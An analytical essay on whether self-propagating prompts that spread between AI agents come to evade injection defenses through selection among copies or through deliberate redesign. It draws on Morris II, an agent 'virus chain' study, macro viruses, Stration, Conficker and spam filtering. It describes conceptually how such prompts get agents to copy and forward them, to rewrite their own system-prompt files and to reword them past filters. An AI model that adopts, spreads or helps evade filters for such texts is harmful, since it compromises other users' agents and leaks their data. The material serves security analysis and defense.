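# Whether self-propagating prompts evolve past injection defenses or are redesigned by their authors

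## Self-propagating prompts, injection defenses and the meaning of selection

A self-propagating prompt is a text that induces an AI agent to adopt it and to send it, or a version of it, to other agents. An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it read mail, keep files, run programs and send messages, often with no person approving each step. A host is an agent that has taken in such a text and may pass it on, and a hop is a transmission from one host to the next.

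Companies that run agents try to block self-propagating prompts, but some get through. Defenses may remove the versions they can catch while the rest multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Or somebody may notice that a prompt has stopped working and write a better one. Which of these happens affects what a defender should do. If survivors are multiplying, catching copies early should help, because fewer copies mean fewer chances for an evasive one to appear. It helps much less against a person who can write a new version from scratch.

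### Prompt injection and Morris II

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. When a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the model receives the request and the page together and cannot reliably tell instructions from text it is only meant to read. Whoever controls the page can therefore put instructions in it. This is prompt injection, a name that the programmer Simon Willison popularized in September 2022. Some cases are petty, such as job applicants putting invisible white text in their résumés to get a good rating from the model that screens them.

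An injection defense is any measure meant to stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads. Some defenses detect suspicious text and keep it away from the agent. Others limit what the agent can do, so that even if it obeys, it cannot, for example, email strangers.

An ordinary injection ends with the agent that reads it. To spread, the text must reappear in that agent's output, and the output must reach another agent. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents a working example, which it describes as the first worm aimed at networks of AI applications. The worm is called Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The paper defines the prompt at its core in two forms. In the simpler one, G(x) → x, the model G receives the prompt x and outputs x again. In the other, G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x, the prompt sits inside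 a longer input, and the model outputs it together with a payload that does the harm the attacker intends. The model's output, which would ordinarily be data, is therefore another prompt. Cohen and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

One of the two targets was an email assistant with retrieval-augmented generation, which means it stores past mail and, when drafting a reply, pastes the most relevant stored messages into the model's input. If an attacker mails the prompt to Alice, her assistant stores it. When Bob later writes to Alice about something related, her assistant retrieves the attacker's message, the model follows the instructions in it, and the reply to Bob contains the prompt along with addresses and phone numbers from Alice's mail. Bob's assistant stores the reply and can then spread the prompt in the same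 way, without Alice or Bob having clicked on anything.

The tests, on 50 real emails from one researcher's account, found a trade-off between retrieving the poisoned message and reproducing its prompt. When the assistant supplied Google's Gemini Pro with 5 to 15 stored messages, the model reproduced the prompt and leaked data every time, but the assistant retrieved the poisoned message for only 5 to 10 percent of incoming emails. With 35 or more messages, the assistant retrieved it at least 65 percent of the time, but the model mostly failed to reproduce the prompt. The prompt spread fastest between these extremes, reaching one new host for every two to five emails received. The tests used 25 incoming emails per setting, so small differences mean little. A copy counted only if it matched the original string exactly, though Cohen and colleagues note that a partial copy might have worked just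 as well. Their figures are therefore a lower bound on copy fidelity, the share of copies that preserve what the prompt needs to keep spreading.

The researchers did all of this in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves. An updated version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became a standard research collection. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration, which establishes only that such a worm is feasible. Since then, *AgentWorm* (2026) has described an attack that spreads by taking over the configuration files of agents on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Joos (2026) has also reported, in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that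 hides inside Word docs*, on a prompt that Microsoft's Copilot assistant carries from one Word document into the next.

### The virus chain

In Morris II, the software stores the message and the model repeats a string, so the spread depends little on the agent's choices. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how one agent persuades another to adopt a text and pass it on. Its "virus chain" is a toy model of a large network whose members meet briefly and afterwards remember only what they wrote down.

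Each agent works in sessions in its own sandbox, an isolated computer that it can use freely. At the end of each session, the experimenters wipe the agent's context, the transcript of everything it has read and written, and only its files remain. By default, it has an empty memory file and a file called SOUL.md, and it can edit both. The software inserts the contents of SOUL.md into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else. This setup imitates OpenClaw.

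To start a chain, the experimenters write the text into the first agent's SOUL.md. They then run a fixed number of sessions, N, each pairing that agent with a new one. The two can exchange messages or ignore each other. Afterwards, a language model judge reads the exchange and any changed files. It counts the new agent as infected if the files both substantially reflect the text's content and contain directives likely to make the agent spread it on waking. A new agent that was enthusiastic in conversation but wrote nothing down does not count, because nothing from the conversation would survive the wipe.

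The experimenters then run another N sessions, divided evenly among the newly infected agents, in which those agents meet new partners. If six sessions yield one infection, the infection rate at that hop is about 16 percent. Fixing N keeps the experiment manageable, because the number of sessions would otherwise grow exponentially with each hop when a text spreads successfully. The experimenters can still tell from the rate whether the text could spread exponentially, which tends to happen once each host meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the infection probability. At p = 0.25, a host would have to meet more than four.

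The even division also lets the chain show selection. Two hosts with different versions get the same number of chances, so if one version wins over more newcomers, more of the next round's hosts will carry it. In the basic set-up, though, no filter stands between the agents, and a text has to overcome only the newcomer's own reluctance. The agents also start with little to do, can rewrite their own system prompts and have ten or more turns to talk. Papadopoulos and colleagues list all of this among the study's limitations. These conditions probably make spread easier than it would be among agents busy with work.

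The experimenters produced the texts that started the chains with what they call an evolutionary algorithm, a name that could mislead because all the rewriting took place between runs, outside the chain. For most of the texts, a language model, usually Kimi K2.5, rewrote candidates, the experimenters scored the results by how well they spread over two hops, and the best went back for more rewriting. A prompt's author is a person or AI system that deliberately writes or revises it and releases it from outside the chain of copying. By that standard, Kimi K2.5 was an author.

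### What natural selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population vary, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, allowed that it might be cultural, and concluded that anything in nature with these properties may evolve.

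One of his examples involves RNA molecules instead of organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and they obtained a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor of the copying. Without the inhibitor, the original and the mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. With it, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand would make up half the mixture after about 39 minutes. Without the inhibitor, its share would stay at one in a thousand. An injection defense could act on a population of prompts as the inhibitor acted on the RNA.

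Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrects the third principle in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Parents must pass the trait to their offspring, but they need not pass on their reproductive success. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in the family, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings an advantage.

For a self-propagating prompt, the trait of interest is evasion, the ability to get past a defense that stops other versions. Variation means that the copies in circulation differ in this ability. If every host reproduces the same string, a filter that recognizes one copy will recognize them all.

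Inheritance means that copies of an evasive version tend to be evasive too. It fails when a copy gets through only because the filter was down for an hour, since its descendants are no better at evading the filter. It also fails if hosts reword the text so freely that the next copy loses the evasive property. Copying doesn't have to be exact, though. Godfrey-Smith points out that parent and offspring only have to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations, so a loose paraphrase can still inherit the evasive property.

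Differential reproduction means that evasive versions infect more new hosts than other versions do because they are evasive. Reproducing faster can have the same effect as producing more copies. If two prompts each infect two new hosts, but one takes a day and the other takes a week, the faster one will soon be much more common. Deletion alone does not meet the condition. A scan that clears half the infected mailboxes and happens to catch mostly one version changes the mix of versions at once, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat such culling as only part of natural selection until the survivors have reproduced.

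A defense selects among versions of a prompt only if some copies survive it and some versions survive more often than others. A filter that stops every copy ends the outbreak, and one that stops every version at the same rate shrinks the population without changing its composition. Limits on what an agent can do should often affect all wordings equally, since an agent without permission to send mail cannot send any version of the prompt.

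The conditions for selection do not require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith accepts cases in which new variants are already biased toward what works, but adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome. This qualification matters more for prompts than for RNA, because whatever copies a prompt can interpret its meaning.

### Three ways for evasive versions to become common

A hypothetical outbreak shows the difference. A freight company runs agents that exchange delivery notices with its customers' agents, and someone has inserted a self-propagating prompt into the messages. On Monday evening, 100 agents host the prompt. The next day, each host will try to pass it to four uninfected agents, and technicians will then reset the host, so the prompt survives only by spreading. Every copy that arrives creates a new host. On Tuesday morning, the company switches on a filter.

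Suppose first that 95 of the hosts carry a common version and five carry a variant that the filter rarely recognizes. The filter stops nine in ten copies of the common version and one in ten of the variant, so 38 of 380 attempts with the common version succeed, as do 18 of 20 with the variant. The variant's share of the hosts rises from 5 percent to 32 percent in a day and, at the same rates, reaches 81 percent by Wednesday evening. This is selection among copies, in which the population changes because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. Nobody wrote anything during those two days. The variant already existed on Monday, and selection explains why it spread but not how it originated.

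Now suppose that all 100 hosts carry the common version on Tuesday morning. The hosts are language models, which often reword a text when they pass it on, as the agents in the virus chain did. Forty of them receive word from a customer's system that it has been rejecting certain notices, and they reword the prompt so that it will get through. Forty percent of the copies that the 100 hosts send that day are then evasive before the filter has removed any. This is guided variation, a change that a host makes while copying because it understands the text and alters it toward some end. The end does not have to be evasion. A host might shorten the prompt for a busy reader and by luck produce a version that the filter misses.

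Or suppose that the hosts copy the prompt word for word and it is dying out. Its author has an agent on the company's customer list and notices on Tuesday that copies have stopped reaching that agent. The author writes a new version and sends it to 50 agents on Wednesday. This is deliberate redesign, because the new version did not come from hosts copying Tuesday's survivors. The author may have learned more from the copies that the filter stopped than from those it let through. Under selection among copies, a blocked copy has no effect on later versions, but an author who learns that it was blocked can use that information to redesign the prompt.

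The author in this story could also be an AI system. It differs from a host that rewords the prompt because it sits outside the chain of copying, though the same model could fill either role at different times. The three processes can also happen together. Once the author's new version is in the traffic, it faces the same filter as the old one and outlasts it, so part of its rise is ordinary selection acting on a designed variant. If the company's filter log records only how many messages were stopped, it could show much the same decline whichever of the three processes was at work.

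## The view that evasion arises by survival among copies

In the freight company's first outbreak, a few hosts already carried a version that the filter rarely caught, and two days of filtering made that version the most common. On one view, real outbreaks would go the same way if they grew large enough. The argument's first three premises are the conditions for natural selection: copies of a prompt differ, the differences are inherited, and defenses stop some versions more often than others. The fourth is that some accidental differences make a version evasive and leave it able to spread.

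If all four conditions hold, evasive versions become more common whether or not anybody wants them to. The fourth is the weakest for prompts, but it is easy to leave out because nobody doubts it for bacteria.

Much of the writing that makes this argument is not about prompts. The most detailed version concerns computer viruses, and a recent one concerns entire AI systems. Copying errors damage programs, AI systems and English text in different ways, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

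### Programs, AI systems and prompts

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, asked whether malware could evolve in the biological sense. Their conditions for evolution are close to Lewontin's, and they thought computer viruses did not meet the one requiring variation. Virus writers had long made programs that rewrite or re-encrypt themselves with each copy, so no two copies look alike, but all behave the same way. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this cryptic variation and think it cannot produce differences in fitness, because a scanner that recognizes the behavior catches every copy.

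That claim is too strong, because differences in appearance matter whenever a scanner looks at appearance. In the paper's own example, a random corruption in a nonessential part of the W95/CIH virus produced a copy that most scanners missed and that replicated as before. The distinction is still useful for prompts, since rewording a prompt helps it evade only defenses that look at wording.

Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined malware that changes its behavior by acquiring new functions. They write the original program as a set of functions, M = {M1, M2, ..., MN}, and add an "evolutionary function", EF. In each generation, EF has some probability of adding more functions, which it could take from software already on the infected machine. Borrowing helps because random changes to machine code nearly always break it. The researchers estimate that for a program to evolve, 10 to 40 percent of changes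 should ideally be harmless, whereas ordinary PC code tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of itself. A borrowed function that already works is much more likely than a random change to be harmless, and very occasionally it might help.

Iliopoulos and colleagues described such a program but did not build it. They said that, as far as they knew, people had written all the new viruses of the time, and they conceded that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms. Someone would also have to write EF.

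*Taking the redpill* (2011), which describes an experiment with artificial evolution in PC machine code, identifies the same source of selection. The experiment involved almost no natural selection, but antivirus scanners would put constant pressure on real malware, much as the immune system and antibiotics do on parasites.

In *Evolving AI*, Novella (2026) applies the antibiotic comparison to AI systems that can themselves vary and reproduce. He argues that any controls on such systems would become a selective pressure, and that this would be "exactly like the evolution of antibiotic resistance in bacteria". Bacteria develop resistance quickly because they are numerous and short-lived. Novella mentions prompts only in passing, as something programmers already improve by evolutionary methods.

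Novella was discussing a scientific paper from April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their paper but grant that self-copying by today's AI systems is not yet a consequence of evolution, though they think it could lead to evolution.

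Boudry's question also applies to prompts, where the answer is less reassuring than it is for AI systems. Once someone releases a self-propagating prompt, the hosts do the copying and no breeder chooses among the copies. A real outbreak would therefore be an ecosystem scenario from the first hop, unlike the evolutionary algorithm that produced the texts for the virus chain, which was a breeder scenario.

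Papadopoulos and colleagues briefly apply the argument to prompts. They consider self-propagating prompts a limited threat at present, but they expect larger networks of more capable agents to give more virulent "strains" a better chance to evolve, and they report some evidence of adaptation through selection in their longer runs. Their breeding procedure also revealed a difficulty for the argument. When hosts paraphrased a text at each hop, its message often faded or changed, and one solution that emerged was for the text to request verbatim copying. If selection in the wild also favored such requests, prompts would become better at spreading but lose much of the variation that selection requires.

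### Texts that replicate without an author

The argument so far assumes that a self-propagating prompt already exists. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues looked at whether self-copying texts could arise without anyone writing them. They had in mind earlier experiments in which researchers let random mathematical expressions act on one another, and self-copying expressions appeared and took over.

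In their simplest set-up, the monologue, a model receives a text and each reply becomes its next input. They used three small open models: Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, TinyDolphin with 1.1 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. The random seed changed at every step, so the same input could produce a different reply. A text counted as self-replicating if at least four identical copies appeared at regular intervals, with or without other texts in between.

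Over 15 runs per model, Qwen took a median of 13 steps to reach such a text, and TinyDolphin took 21. Mistral took 191 steps on average. It often repeated itself a few times and then changed a word, such as "essential" to "vital", without changing the meaning. In the published examples, the two smaller models settled on polite offers of help.

A second set-up, the "soup", is closer to a population. It held five texts. At each step, either TinyDolphin or Qwen, chosen at random, responded to one text with others as context, and the response replaced that text. The texts became almost identical, with differences of about two characters that arose because each model used spaces and line breaks differently. When the researchers added Mistral and started from passages in several languages, the soup soon became English-only, since TinyDolphin answered in English whatever the language of the input.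 One of these runs began with the Declaration of Human Rights and ended, after more than 900 messages, with comments on faulty web page code.

So a text can start copying itself without an author, but this is weak support for selection among copies. A monologue contains one text at a time, so the text has no competitors, and it stops changing once the model tends to answer it with more of the same. The soup lost its other languages mainly because one of the models translated text out of them. None of the published examples included a request to send the text to anyone, and there was no defense to get past. The small models also stopped producing new variants within a few dozen steps, which would leave a filter nothing to select from. Mistral's tendency to change the words and keep the meaning is more promising for the argument, because a prompt that evolved past a text filter would have to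 do something similar.

### Word macro viruses

The best precedent for change without an author is the Word macro virus of the 1990s. Word documents could carry macros, small programs in a language called WordBasic. A macro virus was a set of macros that copied itself from an infected document into Word's global template, and from there into other documents. Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros* compared older viruses, which were written in machine code, to eggshells that crack when reshaped, and macro viruses to lumps of clay.

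The difference had several causes. Macros contained comments and other text that did nothing. Many viruses carried more than one copy of their spreading code and a payload that rarely ran. Bontchev adds in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that a virus could have WordBasic skip any line that made no sense, so damage often had no effect.

Ordinary copying errors therefore kept producing new viruses that worked. One virus, NPAD, had more than 70 variants, and Chess attributed virtually all of them to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were payload, and damage there did not affect the code that spread the virus. Other errors stopped viruses from replicating, and Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints a 1999 article, describes these as "devolved" viruses.

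Macro viruses also exchanged parts. Many copied their macros by name, so if another macro with the same name had replaced one of theirs, they copied the replacement, even if it was harmless or came from a different virus. Some variants of the Showoff virus contained a macro from the Rapi virus. One of Bontchev's customers had documents full of pieces of Microsoft's antivirus tool because the Cebu virus copied every macro it found.

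Antivirus programs even created a variant by accident. The Dzt virus consisted of two macros, each able to spread alone. On computers also infected with a virus called Concept, some antivirus programs didn't recognize Dzt, treated everything as Concept and deleted macros by name. This removed one of Dzt's macros and left the other, a working virus that Bontchev calls Dzt.B.

Variants that nobody wrote could spread widely. *The Macro Virus infestation* describes how somebody opened a document infected with the Wazzu virus, probably in a test version of Word 97. Word automatically translated the virus into its new macro language, and the paper says the translated form spread all over the world. But Microsoft's barrier against macro viruses wasn't working in that test version, so the new form did not have to evade it.

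Later versions of Word stored each macro both as text and in compiled form, and Virus Bulletin (1999) explained that the compiled form might still run after accidental corruption had destroyed the text. Scanners that examined different forms could then give different results for the same file.

Chess used Dzt to show how a defense might favor an accidental variant. Suppose many people use a scanner that recognizes only one of the virus's two macros, and the full virus begins to die out. If an accident then destroys the recognized macro on one computer, the other macro spreads undetected until somebody updates the scanner. This could have happened, but Chess presents it as a hypothetical and gives no figures for a variant that became more common because scanners missed it. The corrupted CIH virus did escape most scanners, though Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far it spread. Chess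 expected the most significant new viruses to come from people who wrote them intentionally.

### Whether accidental changes include evasive ones

An accidental change helps a prompt evade a defense only if it alters what the defense recognizes without damaging what the prompt needs to spread. This should happen fairly often if a filter looks for a particular phrase, since any host that paraphrases the prompt may drop the phrase. It should happen much less often if the filter looks for something the prompt needs to spread. Chess recommended that antivirus programs look for a virus's spreading code for this reason, since a virus can lose a comment or a payload and still spread. Iliopoulos and colleagues likewise allowed that even evolving malware might have common features that a scanner could learn to detect.

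A self-propagating prompt has at least one such feature, because it must get its host to pass it on. In one version of the virus chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the newcomers' standing instructions that warned them about self-spreading patterns of thought, without relying on any particular wording of the prompt. No newcomer became infected, and the warning still worked when the experimenters used a language model to try to breed prompts that could get past it. Accidental rewording would presumably need far more attempts than this deliberate search. The search was not exhaustive, though, and Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their procedure as good enough for their experiments rather than optimized.

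The usual reply is that a large number of copies makes up for the rarity of useful changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues accept that only a very small fraction of mutations are beneficial, but a change with a one-in-a-million chance per copy will probably appear at least once in a million copies. They also cite an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and say computer viruses could go through that many within weeks.

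A virus would need a new generation about every minute to do it in three weeks, and a worm that has to wait for the next email would reproduce far more slowly. However, a new metabolism required many mutations, while getting past a filter may take far fewer, as with CIH, which needed only one.

Having many copies doesn't help if no accident produces the change needed to evade a defense, and it helps little if nearly all the copies are identical. The prompt also has to produce those copies first, so the argument from numbers works best for an outbreak that spreads widely before anyone filters it, or that keeps growing in unprotected networks and sending new variants to protected ones. Such an outbreak might have started on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-propagating prompts there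 but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

Novella also replies that AI systems don't have to wait for a lucky mutation. They can create the one they need and try something else if it doesn't work. A host could do the same for the prompt it carries, but that would be guided variation, so survival among copies would explain less of the evasion.

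## The view that human authors engineer evasion

On the design view, human authors do nearly all the work of getting prompts past filters, and evasive versions exist because someone deliberately wrote them. A host that rewords a prompt to get it past a filter does some of this work too. An author who finds that a filter blocks a prompt knows that the next version has to get past that filter. The author can test drafts in private before releasing one, and still has that knowledge after defenders have deleted every copy.

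An author can also make several changes at once, which rarely happens by accident. Suppose a prompt needs three changes to evade a defense, none of them useful alone, and each occurs by accident in one copy in a thousand. If the accidents are independent, all three will occur together in about one copy in a billion.

If this view is right, a defense affects the prompt mainly by giving its author a reason to revise it, and the copies only spread the revised version. Researchers wrote Morris II, but they had no defenders to evade. The best evidence on how authors respond to defenses comes from older malware and spam.

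### Stration

Stration, also called Warezov, was a worm that spread by email among Windows computers. Macalintal (2007), in *The real motive behind Stration*, dates its first variant to 16 August 2006. According to the FBI's *New Virus Identified* (2006), the emails warned of malicious activity from the recipient's computer and came with a program that would supposedly clean it. The program was the worm's downloader, which installed further programs, and the computer then began sending similar emails.

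Infected machines also kept downloading new versions of the worm, as often as every 30 minutes. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said in IT World Canada's *New malware keeps experts guessing* that a program on a server the hacker controlled produced these versions. Earlier malware that varied itself carried the code that changed it, so analysts could work out from one sample what other versions might look like. Stration's makers kept that code on their own server, and analysts did not know how it worked.

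One version every half hour would be 48 a day. Other counts differ, presumably because antivirus companies disagreed about what counted as a variant. Computable (2007) reports that Kaspersky recalled more than twenty a day in October 2006. Wilson (2006), in *Mutating Email Bugs Swarm*, reports that Fortinet counted 495 minor variants of a single major one in five days, or about 100 a day.

The variation was a response to detection. In early October, Virus Bulletin's *Stration worm building steadily* (2006) reported that the worm's controllers were apparently adjusting each generation to get past antivirus signatures, the patterns scanners use to recognize known malware. On 11 November, F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2006) reported that the controllers modified the downloader as soon as the major antivirus programs detected it. F-Secure believed the controllers were watching public scanning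 services to find out when it was detected, but gave no evidence for this.

Most of the changes were probably superficial. F-Secure called the new downloaders "slightly modified", and a feature of its software that stops suspect programs from running still blocked the newest variant in November. The makers seem to have changed the parts of the worm that signatures recognized but left its behavior mostly the same.

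Selection among copies explains little of this. A variant that scanners missed presumably infected more machines than one they caught, but those machines then replaced it with the latest version from the server. Wilson quotes a Fortinet researcher who said that each new variant started from a larger base of infected machines. Selection requires offspring to inherit the traits that helped their parents spread, but here one variant's success helped whichever version came next, even if that version lacked the traits that had made the first evasive.

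Closing servers did not stop the makers either. By Hypponen's count, internet providers had shut down nine of the ten domains that supplied new versions. On 22 November, F-Secure found another domain, registered under a name the makers had used before. Posts from the same day mention the worm's 209th variant. When a hosting company called Atrivo later shut down, Sophos found that the operators had moved to another host.

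The people behind Stration had a spam business to protect. Macalintal found that infected machines downloaded email templates advertising Viagra and other drugs, along with lists that eventually contained about 20 million addresses. The same people were probably using a second malware family, Medbot, to send similar advertisements. Removing every copy of Stration would have left them with the addresses, the customers and another way to send spam.

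### Conficker

Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008. The fullest account is the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security. It describes five versions of the worm and refers to one author, though nobody has publicly identified that person and there may have been several.

Version A appeared on 21 November 2008. Every day, each infected machine calculated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for updates. The author could calculate the list too, register one of the names and leave an update there. The machines accepted only files with the author's digital signature, so nobody else could take them over by registering a name first.

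Version A also relied on an outside website for a file that matches internet addresses to countries. Researchers cut off access to the file, which may have slowed the worm's spread. Version B, released on 29 December, included the file. It could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and it disabled popular antivirus programs.

Defenders could also calculate the daily lists. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 of the names a day by late January 2009 so that the author could not use them. On 12 February, Microsoft announced a coalition to block the names and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. A version known as B++ appeared on 16 February according to the main account in the Rendon Group's report, or 20 February according to a table in the same report.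 About 86 percent of its code resembled version B's, but it could receive updates without contacting any of the listed domains.

Version C was a much larger revision. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Addendum Conficker C Analysis*, estimate that it began to spread on 4 March and kept as little as 15 percent of B's code. The daily list grew from 250 names to 50,000, spread over 110 top-level domains (internet address endings, many of which belong to particular countries). Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. Version C turned off Windows security updates and kept shutting down any of 23 security and repair programs it found running.

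The longer list made blocking harder, but it also reduced the number of machines the author could reach through any one name. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single name that the defenders missed would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day. The defenders needed help from registries in more than 100 countries, and Piscitello reports that some would not block names without a court order.

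The last version, E, appeared on 7 April. It updated machines that already had C, installed fake antivirus software and a program for sending spam, and was set to remove itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group reports speculation that the author was renting the machines to another criminal group.

The longer list is strong evidence of design because blocking the names hurt only Conficker's author. An infected machine that could not reach the author could still infect its neighbors, so the blocking gave copies with longer lists no advantage in spreading. Another repair in version C also suggests design. Version B had used a newly published cryptographic method whose code contained a bug, and C included exactly the fix that the method's inventors had made. Porras and colleagues found that nobody could have used the bug to seize infected machines, so it is hard to see how the fix could have helped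 C spread.

These accounts infer the author's motives from the code and its timing. Porras and colleagues write that the longer list "may represent a direct retort" to the blocking, while Symantec calls it a direct response. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the coalition, who had reason to think the author was reacting to them. Still, the order of events and the precision of the changes make coincidence unlikely.

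Nearly a million machines moved from variant A or B to variant C despite the blocking, because the author's update reached them. C did not have to infect more new machines than its predecessors. A self-propagating prompt that carries its whole text with it cannot be updated this way, so its author has to release a new version and hope that it spreads.

Conficker also shows that a redesigned version does not always become the most common one. By late 2009, C was down to between 300,000 and 400,000 internet addresses, while A and B were still on between five and thirteen million computers. Many owners had never installed Microsoft's patch, so the old versions still worked without being redesigned.

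The malware record probably supports the design view more strongly than a record of prompts would. Machine code breaks easily, so working new versions usually have to come from an author, whereas hosts can reword a prompt without breaking it. Stration and Conficker show that authors can respond quickly and precisely to a defense, but they provide much less evidence about how often an evasive prompt would arise by accident.

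### Spam under filters

Spam is closer to a prompt in that it is mostly text that has to get past a filter and still have its intended effect. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb studied about three years of messages from the SpamArchive collection. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter that applies hundreds of small tests to each message's headers and text, and tracked how many of each month's messages matched each test. They took each test to represent a technique that spammers use to build messages.

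In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with other messages and reported the original figures. Pu and Webb had tracked 495 tests on about 38,889 messages a month from SpamArchive. They classed 236 of the tests (48 percent) as "extinct", meaning that the number of matching messages had fallen to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13 percent) showed "co-existence" with the filter, because they kept matching a steady share of messages to the end. The remaining 195 fluctuated too much for either label or mixed several patterns.

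Irwin and Friedman used 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51 percent of their tests as extinct, 31 percent as co-existing and 18 percent as complex. The extinction figure is close to Pu and Webb's, but this is limited evidence that the studies agree. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counted tests that had hardly ever matched anything. In either study, a test might go extinct because spammers gave up a technique or because they altered it just enough that the test no longer matched.

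Spam does not normally reproduce, although the evolutionary terms suggest a population of organisms. Recipients rarely forward it, and a spammer decides what to send next. "Extinction" therefore mostly means that spammers stopped doing something. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, a later study of fifteen years of spam, Wang, Irani and Pu still speak of evolution, but they connect spam's persistence with the growing dedication and sophistication of spammers.

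The terms could describe selection among spammers or their tools, as well as spammers' choices. Spammers whose messages get through earn more and can afford to send more, and others may copy their methods or buy the same software. A technique could then become common even if nobody who used it knew why it worked. Monthly percentages can't show whether such selection happened, because that would require knowing who sent each message and where the sender had learned the technique.

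The 64 persistent tests are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the design view, because a spammer trying to evade a filter should drop whatever the filter recognizes. Perhaps removing those features often wasn't worth the effort. SpamAssassin combines many tests to judge a message, and Irwin and Friedman found that the messages they studied matched about nine on average, so removing one feature might have made no difference. Many recipients also used another filter or none. Authors can redesign a text to evade a particular defense, but they have little reason to while enough copies still get through.

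### Selection among drafts

Design can itself involve selection, because authors try many versions and keep the ones that work. Storm, another worm of Stration's time, had more than 40,000 variants, according to Computerwoche's *RSA*, and it is hard to believe anybody planned each one. The evolutionary algorithm that produced the virus chain's starting texts also built each round of drafts on the most successful earlier ones, a process that meets Lewontin's conditions.

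A defender of the design view can accept all of this and reply that the selection happened among drafts. Suppose the author in the freight company's outbreak writes twenty new versions on Tuesday night, tests them privately and sends out only the best. Selection helped to produce the new prompt, but the other nineteen versions never reached a host. The copies already in circulation were not part of the test, so their survival cannot explain the result. Deleting those copies would not have limited the number of drafts, and the failed drafts may have taught the author what to avoid.

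The reply is less convincing when an author tests versions by releasing them. An author might release twenty versions, see which infects the most hosts and base the next version on that one. The author still redesigns the prompt deliberately, but how well each version spread determines which one the author starts from. How much of the eventual evasion to credit to selection then depends on how much the author changes and how much carries over from the chosen version.

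Stration and Storm do not seem to have worked this way. Stration's makers replaced a downloader once scanners caught it. Storm's variants went out in short bursts, and a variant often stopped circulating before antivirus companies had a signature for it. Neither account mentions the makers building on whichever variant had spread furthest, although analysts who never saw the generating program could easily have missed that.

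The number of drafts also depends on how much work each one takes. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied the Mirai network of hijacked routers and cameras, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had to do the work of adapting Mirai to each new kind of chip. He expects AI to "redistribute" such work, which would let an author test far more versions before releasing one.

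## The view that AI systems do the revising

A language model can revise a self-propagating prompt in two places. An author can run the model on a private server, where it drafts new versions much as the program on Stration's server produced new downloaders. A host can also revise the prompt, since every host is a language model that has to read it before passing it on. Neither case is clearly evolution or human engineering. The model does most of the engineering on the author's server. Changes made by hosts arise during copying, as mutations do, but a host may have made them for a reason.

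Defenders would also face different problems depending on where the revising happens. An author who uses a model to revise the prompt still has to watch the outbreak, pay for the server and release each version, so arresting that person should end the revisions. If hosts revise the prompt, it can keep changing after its author has lost interest.

### Guided and blind variation

Natural selection usually works on blind variation, a concept the psychologist Donald Campbell explained in a 1960 paper on creative thought. Variation is blind when variants arise without advance knowledge of which will succeed. A useful variant is no more likely to appear when the organism needs it than at any other time, and a new attempt isn't informed by how the last one failed. Some variants can still be much more common than others, as long as their usefulness isn't the reason.

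The term guided variation comes from *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson. It describes a person who picks up a practice by imitation, improves it through experience or reasoning, and then serves as an example for others. In one of their models, a learner copies a trait with value X, but experience favors the value H. The learner ends up between them, at aX + (1 − a)H, where a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.75, the population's average distance from H shrinks by a quarter every generation. This happens even if everyone starts with the same value, whereas selection cannot change a population of identical individuals.

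A change to a prompt can be guided toward one end and blind with respect to another. For example, a host may shorten a prompt for a busy reader, without trying to get it past a filter, and the shorter version happens to pass.

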